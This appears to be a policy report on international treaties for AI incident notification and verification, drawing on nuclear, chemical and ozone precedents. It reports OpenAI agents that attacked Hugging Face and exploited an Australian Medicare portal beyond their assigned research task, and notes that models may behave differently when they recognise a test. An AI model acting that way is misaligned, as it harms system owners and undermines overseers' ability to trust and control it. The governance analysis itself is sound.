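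OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, having been slow to realise its own role. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found out that its own models had carried out the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

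CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Both articles rely on OpenAI's own technical report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI commissioned two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their work is not an independent check on the earlier weeks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards already used in the company's public products would have detected the attack.

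Both companies are American. A duty that applied only to harm across borders, like the nuclear one, might not have required the United States to tell anyone, even though the same models could reach websites in any country.

#### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs and found that an agent had entered an Australian government website a month before the attack. The company had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute and then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

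OpenAI said in an email that the agent had found a way to make the server follow commands sent through its public page without a password. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

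The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened:

| Period | Days | Cause of the delay | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the breach | Better monitoring of agents |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A deadline for developers |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning moved slowly through the government | A contact point staffed at all hours |

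TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates of the breach and its discovery. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent entered the portal. OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check.

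Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Why an alliance did not speed up the warning

Australia and the United States share intelligence, but Albanese said his government had received no notification before OpenAI's email. Close ties help governments share what they know, but in this case OpenAI had the information. A treaty that only required the American government to warn Australia would not have helped either, unless American officials had learned of the breach from another source.

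The nuclear convention puts its duty on states too, but governments license nuclear plants and make operators report accidents. Hopp and colleagues point out that this applies to private and public facilities alike. Governments know much less about what AI developers do in their own tests. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

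Australia could pass a law requiring foreign developers to report such incidents to it directly, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting law would work for a company that could lose Australian customers, but a similar law would do little for a country where the developer has no business.

Bilateral ties probably mattered after 10 September. OpenAI offered to brief Australian officials and supply evidence, and Albanese could raise the incident with the company's chief executive. An American developer that found its agent inside an Iranian ministry's computers might hesitate to send technical details to Tehran before checking whether American sanctions allowed it. A convention's notification clause could require the American government to permit the warning or send it through an international body, which may be the most useful thing such a clause could do for states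 without ties.

### Designing an AI notification clause

An AI notification system now has considerable support. At the Security Council meeting in September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed notices for incidents that matter to global security. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in India's Tribune, notes that leaders of 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration asking governments to report serious incidents to one another, but that the United States and China have not said which incidents should be reported through their new channel. A treaty would need to specify which incidents states should report.

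#### A definition of a serious incident

The health regulations' combination of a short list and general questions would suit AI. A treaty could require states to always report the theft of a frontier model's weights, an agent still running outside its developer's control, and an AI system that has disabled a hospital or power grid. For other incidents, officials could ask whether the incident caused or could have caused serious harm, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether the same thing could happen in other countries, and whether a warning would help those countries protect themselves.

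For the Medicare breach, the answer is arguably no to the question about harm and yes to the other three. A definition based only on damage would have excluded the breach, even though other governments could have used a warning about it to check their own websites.

#### A severity threshold

If two positive answers were enough, as they are for diseases, governments would receive far too many notices, because any surprising fault in a widely used model is both unexpected and likely to occur elsewhere. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If only one run in a million produced a notifiable event, there would be 1,000 notices for every billion runs.

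A sensible threshold might be that the system acted without permission on computers outside the developer's control, or that the incident was on the list. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would count. Strange behaviour that stayed inside a developer's own network would not, which is a drawback because the signs that OpenAI missed began there. States could report such cases in a regular summary instead, which would give other governments some idea of what to watch for without an urgent warning each time.

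#### A deadline

The nuclear convention requires notice "forthwith", a word that is easy to interpret loosely. A limit in hours is clearer if everyone knows when it starts. It should start when a developer has good reason to suspect an incident. If it started only after the developer had finished investigating, OpenAI's 30 days might have been acceptable. The first notice should be allowed to be incomplete, as it is for nuclear accidents.

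If OpenAI had been given 24 hours to tell the American government, and the government another 24 hours to warn Australia, Australia would have known by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. These deadlines would not have affected the previous 54 days.

#### A duty to make developers report

Each party would have to pass a law requiring its developers to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them. The law should also require developers to monitor their AI agents and keep logs. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting incidents by making little effort to detect them.

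The nuclear convention covers the activities of companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control", and an AI clause could use similar words. If a developer was based in one country and its agent ran in a data centre in another, both states would then have to give warning. Duplicate notices would be a minor nuisance, but without this shared duty each government might assume that the other had given warning.

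Heavy penalties for the incident itself could discourage honest reports. Governments could promise to treat prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, though they would probably want to keep the option of using a report as evidence for prosecution.

#### A clearing house

An international office could receive notices of AI incidents, forward them and keep a list of contact points, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. In Australia's case, OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, which suggests testing those contacts regularly, for instance by sending an unannounced message at night.

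The office should also accept reports from victims, companies and researchers, as the WHO does. If a hospital noticed a strange intrusion but could not tell who was behind it, the office could ask every party with frontier developers to have them search their logs. A state could falsely deny involvement, and the ruthenium case suggests that the office could do little about it. But a developer may not know what its agents have done, as OpenAI did not at first in July, and in that case asking might be enough to find the source.

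#### Protection for sensitive details

A notice that explains exactly how an agent entered a server can help others repeat the attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants companies to be required to share full traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Defenders would learn a great deal from these traces, but so would attackers if anyone published them before the flaw was fixed.

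The state whose systems were breached has the strongest claim to the details, because it has to repair those systems. Other parties could receive a general description at first and more information once the repair was complete. It would be useful to add the nuclear assistance convention's rule that states may use confidential information only for the agreed purpose, but a government would have little reason to trust a rival to obey it.

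A treaty clause should specify the minimum information that no state may withhold from a country at risk: when the incident happened, which systems it affected, whether the agent is still active and how to stop it. Otherwise, a government could send a notice on time but cite national security to leave out everything that mattered. This requirement would still let the developer keep the model's design and most of its logs private.

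## Checking and enforcing compliance among states that distrust each other

If India sent Pakistan no warnings about AI for a year, Pakistan could not tell whether India had had no incidents or had kept them secret. Pakistan would need verification, meaning checks on whether the other parties to a treaty are keeping their obligations. It would also need some way to respond if it found India cheating. Friendly governments have fairly easy ways of doing both, which states without ties mostly lack.

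### What states without ties are missing

Governments with normal relations learn a lot about each other without inspections. Diplomats talk to local officials, companies publish accounts for foreign investors, and engineers meet at conferences and change jobs. The United States gets almost none of this information from North Korea, so it relies on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors. Secret intelligence is hard to use in public because releasing it can reveal how a government obtained it.

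Governments can bargain with trade, visas and air routes. A state that wants better access for its exports may accept awkward questions about its data centres in return. Two states without these ties have no such concessions to offer each other, so an AI dispute between them is harder to settle.

States without bilateral ties also have no low-risk way to retaliate. In March 2018 Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent and expelled 23 Russian diplomats, which it could do because Russia had an embassy in London. The same month, the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea for using another nerve agent to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of its leader. These sanctions made little difference because earlier ones had already stopped nearly all trade and aid. A government with nothing left to withdraw may have to choose between a protest and a much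 more dangerous response, such as an air strike.

An international body can partly make up for the lack of bilateral ties. It can inspect a state that its rivals cannot visit, and its members may be able to withhold trade or aid even if the complaining state has none to withhold.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five of its parties to have nuclear weapons. The others must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under these checks, known as safeguards, each state first tells the agency what material it has, where it is and how each facility is laid out. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the state's accounts.

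Between visits, cameras record what happens in sensitive areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats this system as a precedent for monitoring AI chips. It cites agency figures of over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and counts more than 700 declared facilities.

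Checking declared nuclear material does not reveal a secret site. Iraq ran a hidden nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol that entitles inspectors to more information and lets them visit other places at short notice. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

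The agency can still catch a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors see them. The United States could not have taken the samples itself, but its suspicions became part of the agency's case, which other governments could examine.

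The inspectors report through the director general to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit. The board, not the inspectors, decides by majority vote whether a state is in non-compliance, and it can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993. North Korea eventually left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. For years the inspectors had given Washington measurements of Iran's uranium that it could not have obtained otherwise, but they could not make Iran stop enriching uranium or protect the sites from attack.

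Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declared, consolidated chips being easier to disable, but a state with a hostile neighbour might fear that declaring its AI data centres would give that neighbour a list of targets. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. An AI convention could reduce this risk by protecting declared data centres in the same way, though a state would still have to believe that its rival would keep the promise in a crisis.

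### Chemical weapons and inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows any party to demand that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect another party. Parties must declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that make or use certain listed chemicals. They have declared 97 former weapons plants, according to Scher and colleagues, and OPCW inspectors have watched parties destroy their declared stockpiles. The inspectors also make routine visits to chemical companies.

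If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

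In theory, this procedure suits states without ties well, because the accuser needs neither the other side's consent nor many allies. But no party used it in the convention's first 28 years. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the city and did not demand an inspection in Russia. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which poison it was but did not identify its maker. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing and make the accused look innocent, or that the accused will demand one in return.

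The rules would also need to change for AI. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets. This is reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors can still take samples from the pipes, but in a data centre inspectors need to examine the computers themselves, and 108 hours is enough time to delete a model.

If a party does not correct a breach, the conference of the parties can suspend its rights. In 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The OPCW can refer grave cases to the Security Council, but Russia had already used its veto there to protect Syria.

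### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify this, and acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to do it.

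The draft relies on thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It also limits how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored sites, measured in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
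| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The limits were strict even when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 existing models were already above the ban's threshold. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

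The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore reach the monitored range with undeclared chips, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

A cheater might link several small sets of chips over the internet. If the links worked perfectly, 20 sets of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only about five weeks and would cost about $10 million. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster and bans research into training methods that avoid monitored sites, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

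#### Monitoring the chips

Parties would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities and give a register of them to a new technical body. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

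A chip's location does not show what it is being used for, so the draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Operators could declare what their chips had been used for, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. If the technical body still could not tell whether the chips were being used for something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off.

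The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without using much electricity or buying unusual equipment.

#### Who would be in charge

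The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Scher and colleagues argue that the two governments' participation is essential and that a small council can act faster. Only these two governments would have the right to receive everything the technical body learned.

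This arrangement would do more to reassure the United States and China about each other than to help states without ties. If Pakistan suspected that India had a secret data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, and India would have to open the site within 24 hours if the council approved. But approval would have to be unanimous, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of India or of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

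*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI text published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would suit Pakistan better. It gives every party a vote in a conference and lets a 15-member council approve inspections by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the treaty's council, but none of them could block an inspection alone, which might make this version harder for the great powers to accept.

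#### Outsiders and the use of force

States outside the MIRI agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A party that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters.

Under the draft, parties could take "protective actions" against any state, party or not, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft justifies them as self-defence, which is legally doubtful because the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The parties also cannot waive a non-party's right not to be attacked. Some states might join mainly for fear of the consequences of staying out, and others might decide they needed to hide their chips.

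### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews other proposals and puts forward its own treaty, which would allow frontier development to continue under supervision. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold. It doesn't specify a number; AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold.

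The international proposals in their review would start regulation at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, which would leave states much to argue about. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

Developers of models above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- The institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings.
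- Accredited private auditors could check whether the developer protected its weights and other secrets.
- Private auditors could also check how the developer managed risk, including whether its staff took safety seriously.

An institute would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. The proposal's summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its detailed recommendations make governments responsible for carrying out a pause. A government that did not want to stop its leading company could therefore delay or refuse, and other parties would need some way to respond.

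It is also unclear what evidence should convince an institute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute that interpreted its duty strictly might therefore have to stop every model above the threshold. If it instead accepted the absence of bad test results as enough, it could approve a model with dangers nobody had thought to test for.

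The proposal also relies on institutes accepting each other's results, which would be a problem for states without ties because an institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Britain and the United States have tested models jointly, but they are allies. India would have little reason to accept a Pakistani institute's assurance about a Pakistani model, particularly a military one. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. It would make sense for that institution to do some of the testing too.

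### Which checks exist today

Both drafts combine established methods with ones that engineers have not yet developed. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify an AI treaty, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into chips. The table adds Scher and colleagues' assessments from 2025.

| Check | State of the method |
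|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Governments already use them, but smugglers and false buyers can defeat them |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Can reveal very large data centres, but not small clusters |
| On-site inspection | Routine for nuclear and chemical sites, but no international body has the power to inspect AI data centres |
| Testing of models by public institutes | In use, but usually with the developer's agreement |
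| Rerunning declared work | Technically plausible, but inspectors would need access to code, data and chips |
| Secure monitoring devices in chips | Still in development, with two to five years as the estimate for versions that could resist a state |

Large computing sites are easier to detect than small ones. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore far below what outsiders can reliably detect, so enforcing it would depend on honest national authorities and whistleblowers.

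It is also easier to check that nobody is training a large new model than to check what an existing one is doing. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption weakens as developers give more of their research to AI agents. Inspectors might then have to examine the daily work of a data centre, which could include company secrets and private conversations.

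### Putting pressure on states that stay outside

Even a well-verified treaty can fail if developers move to a country that has not joined. The Montreal Protocol faced this problem with ozone-depleting chemicals. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties and, later, to stop exporting them to non-parties, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers. The import ban then extended to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosols.

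Article 4 also lets the parties lift the restrictions on a non-party that follows the protocol's rules and supplies the data to prove it. An AI convention could use a similar clause for Taiwan, or for a government that some parties do not recognise. The parties could then trade with it without first settling whether it is a state.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The effect of the trade limits is hard to isolate. South Korea, which had its own producers and large exports, joined in 1992, and the restrictions were probably one reason. But rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones change their factories, and companies developed affordable substitutes. An AI treaty might need similar inducements, such as access to computing power for permitted uses.

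Parties to a frontier AI treaty could restrict other states' access to chips, cloud computing or markets. Chips are the closest equivalent to the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If those suppliers' governments cooperated, most states outside the treaty would have no quick alternative. China is developing its own supply chain, so it could stay outside the treaty for longer.

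An export ban would achieve little if an outsider could rent the same chips over the internet. The MIRI draft does not automatically ban such rentals, because inspectors would be monitoring the data centres anyway, but it says that parties could ban them. A less drastic rule would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues recommend this, and governments could start before there is a treaty.

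Parties could also keep outsiders' AI products out of their markets. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether states enforced common standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent, since it bars systems that break its rules from the European market, though exclusion depends on the product, not its country of origin.

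Market limits would most affect companies with many foreign customers and would have very little effect on a military laboratory. They would also be hard to extend to goods made with the help of AI. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with ozone-damaging chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents, and decided that this was impractical. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether a forbidden model had helped design a car.

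All these measures depend on the outsider having something to lose. North Korea already has very little legal access to advanced chips, so a treaty could take little more away from it. Other governments could in theory put pressure on the United States by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, but American companies design most AI chips and run much of the world's cloud computing, so American retaliation could hurt the treaty's members more than their restrictions hurt the United States.

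### Whether treaties change what states do

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (PNAS, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 they considered to be of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

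One study found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Scholefield and colleagues reasonably cite it in support of trade incentives, but threatening to withhold chips does not turn a security treaty into a trade treaty. Trade agreements may work because each party benefits every day from keeping them, whereas the main benefit of an AI safety treaty would be preventing a disaster.

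Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more by spreading norms among governments than through slow legal processes. Norms might spread less easily among states whose officials rarely meet. A regular conference would at least bring those officials together, though it is uncertain how much that would change their behaviour.

There are good reasons not to apply the average to every treaty. States choose which treaties to join, so researchers cannot simply compare members with non-members. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that governments often sign what they already intended to do, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. But if states with the worst problems join to get help or improve their reputation, members may look worse than non-members even when the treaty is improving their conduct.

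A treaty can also affect states that never join. If non-members copy its rules or lose access to the banned goods, the difference between them and members shrinks, and the treaty seems less effective than it is. The Montreal Protocol has no non-members left, so researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it, which is much less certain.

Stricter monitoring can also make compliance look worse than it is. Christopher Fariss showed in 2014 that organisations monitoring human rights had become stricter over time, so a government could improve while its scores stayed the same. Joining the Convention against Torture had appeared to be linked to worse abuse, but after he corrected for this change, it was linked to better conduct. Similarly, a good reporting system for AI would reveal more incidents in its first years, and critics might conclude that the treaty had made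 AI more dangerous.

High compliance doesn't prove that a treaty works. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply because a treaty asks for little more than they would have done anyway. They expected deeper cooperation to need stronger enforcement. By that reasoning, high compliance with the Council of Europe's AI convention would be weak evidence that it works, while a treaty like the MIRI draft would give states strong reasons to cheat.

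### AI agents that follow treaties

Governments are likely to use AI agents for more of their own work, including military planning and cyber operations. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build these agents to obey particular treaties. An agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that would violate the treaty.

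Before acting, the agent would look for treaty rules that its task might break and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a body the parties had set up. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed limit. For example, if India and Pakistan had promised not to attack each other's power grids, an Indian agent could reject an order to shut down a Pakistani power station.

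The design appeals to rivals because they might need fewer inspections. India could keep its agents' missions secret as long as Pakistan knew that the agents would not attack its grid. The design would also deal with agents that might break a treaty without orders because they calculated that this would help their government. If an Indian agent did this, Pakistan could not distinguish it from a deliberate attack and might retaliate.

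AI models are becoming reasonably good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition. The judges gave them average to superior scores, with a few close to full marks, and found them well organised but weaker on substantive analysis. Such work might be good enough for a routine question, but perhaps not for deciding whether a cyber operation breaks a treaty.

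The main difficulty is proving to a rival that the agents follow the treaty and will keep following it. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Their written reasoning may not help, because it does not always match how they reach an answer. In experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary law, but then relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

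Even a perfect test would apply only to the agent that Pakistan's experts had examined. India could then retrain or replace that agent, or give the forbidden task to a human. To rule this out, Pakistan would need continuing access to the computers that ran India's agents, which is the kind of intrusion the proposal is meant to reduce. For now, the proposal seems more useful for keeping a government's own agents within the law than for assuring it about an enemy's agents.

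The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI was slow to notice that breach even with full access to its own records, and a hostile government would have far less information.

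## Framework conventions and their protocols

The MIRI draft puts its bans, compute thresholds and inspections into a single treaty, so a government must accept all of them or stay out. A framework convention requires less of governments at first because it leaves the difficult details to protocols. The method has a mixed record. It produced limits on ozone-damaging chemicals in under four years, but the tobacco convention's only protocol took fifteen years.

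### How the two steps work

A framework convention normally has three kinds of clauses, according to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas's study of whether AI needs such a treaty. Some set the aims of the convention and all its protocols, including those not yet drafted. Others impose duties that are broad and vague but still binding, such as taking measures against a risk. The rest create institutions, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat that does the administrative work between meetings.

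Negotiators leave out whatever they cannot agree on. For AI, this would probably include which models the rules cover, what test results should stop a release, and who may inspect a data centre.

A protocol usually begins when the conference decides that the parties need one. The conference gives a working group a mandate, which sets out what the group may negotiate and often sets a deadline. The secretariat then sends the draft to every party. The climate and tobacco conventions require it to do this at least six months before the vote. If the conference adopts the text, each state decides whether to ratify it. A protocol has its own conditions for entry into force, so it can take effect among some parties while others are still debating it.

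Villalobos and Maas note that most protocols are closed to states outside the parent convention. But a party to the convention can usually stay out of a protocol, and it keeps its seat at the conference if it does. Its legislature may object, it may be unable to afford the measures, or it may expect to benefit from other countries' restraint without joining. If India and Pakistan both joined an AI framework but only India joined its protocol on incident warnings, neither would owe the other a warning under that protocol.

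Negotiators can require states that join a framework convention to accept some of its protocols. To join the UN convention on inhumane weapons, for example, a state must accept at least two, so it cannot join only to attend meetings. It can choose the two it objects to least.

### Ozone, climate and tobacco

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Time from the convention's adoption to the treaty's entry into force |
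|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3 years 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| UN climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 1 year 10 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 24 years 6 months |
| Tobacco convention | May 2003 | February 2005 | 1 year 9 months |
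| Protocol on illicit tobacco trade | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15 years 4 months |

In 1985 governments met in Vienna to discuss CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict their use in sprays, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. The governments could not agree, so they adopted a convention on research and general cooperation and asked the UN's environment programme to arrange talks on a protocol. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two and a half years later, required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

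Villalobos and Maas observe that the convention and the protocol took effect within four months of each other. The process was slower than this makes it look, because the convention took three and a half years to enter into force.

The climate convention set no binding limit on emissions. Its parties decided in 1995 that this was inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with targets for industrialised countries only. A few months earlier the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

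The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it had 55 parties, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17. Without the United States, the protocol depended on Russia, because the remaining industrialised states accounted for only 47 per cent. Russia ratified it in late 2004. An AI protocol that required both the United States and China to join would give each of them the same power to block it.

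The Paris Agreement, which is effectively a protocol to the UN climate convention, entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. Each government sets its own target, which made the agreement much easier to accept. The United States has since left the agreement, and announced in January 2026 that it would also leave the convention.

The tobacco convention itself requires each party, within three years of joining, to put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of cigarette packs. Smuggling was more complicated, and the parties spent almost five years negotiating a protocol that requires its members to license manufacturers and track packs through the supply chain. A protocol for tracking AI chips might look quite similar. Only about 70 of the convention's 183 parties have joined the tobacco protocol, so it links about 2,400 pairs of states, or one in seven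 of the 16,653 pairs linked by the convention.

### Why the ozone treaties were fast

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. The negotiators in Montreal did not wait for proof that CFCs were responsible, but the discovery made the danger easy to explain to the public. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents may have had a similar effect for AI. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that a consensus on the need to discuss AI safety is only now emerging at the UN. Sharp disagreements remain among governments, especially between rich and poor countries, over which risks matter.

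Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. DuPont could hope to sell the replacements. Frontier AI also has few producers, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were among those who called for slower development in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But a developer that holds back a more capable model has no equally capable substitute to sell.

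Limits on CFCs were also fairly easy to define. The Montreal Protocol initially controlled eight chemicals, and officials could count the tonnes that each country made, imported and exported. A limit on computing power would become less reliable as training methods improved, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

The most important difference between CFCs and AI is probably the attitude of the leading producer's government. American officials pushed for strict ozone rules because their studies found that the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs. No government thought CFCs would decide the balance of power. The United States now opposes global rules for AI and competes with China in the technology, so the politics of an AI convention would look more like those of the Kyoto Protocol than those of the Montreal Protocol.

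### Proposals for an AI framework

#### Villalobos and Maas

Villalobos and Maas wanted to avoid a split into two rival treaties. They thought the United States and its allies might conclude one on model safety, with rules loose enough to protect their lead, while developing countries, perhaps led by China, negotiated another on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could include general duties on both subjects, giving each side a reason to join, and leave the specifics to protocols.

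They also argue that a framework suits a technology whose effects are uncertain. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma: early on, they know too little about a technology to write good rules, and by the time they understand it, people depend on it and it is hard to change. A detailed treaty written under pressure could bind states to the wrong rules for decades. A framework would let governments create the institutions now and write the technical rules when they know more.

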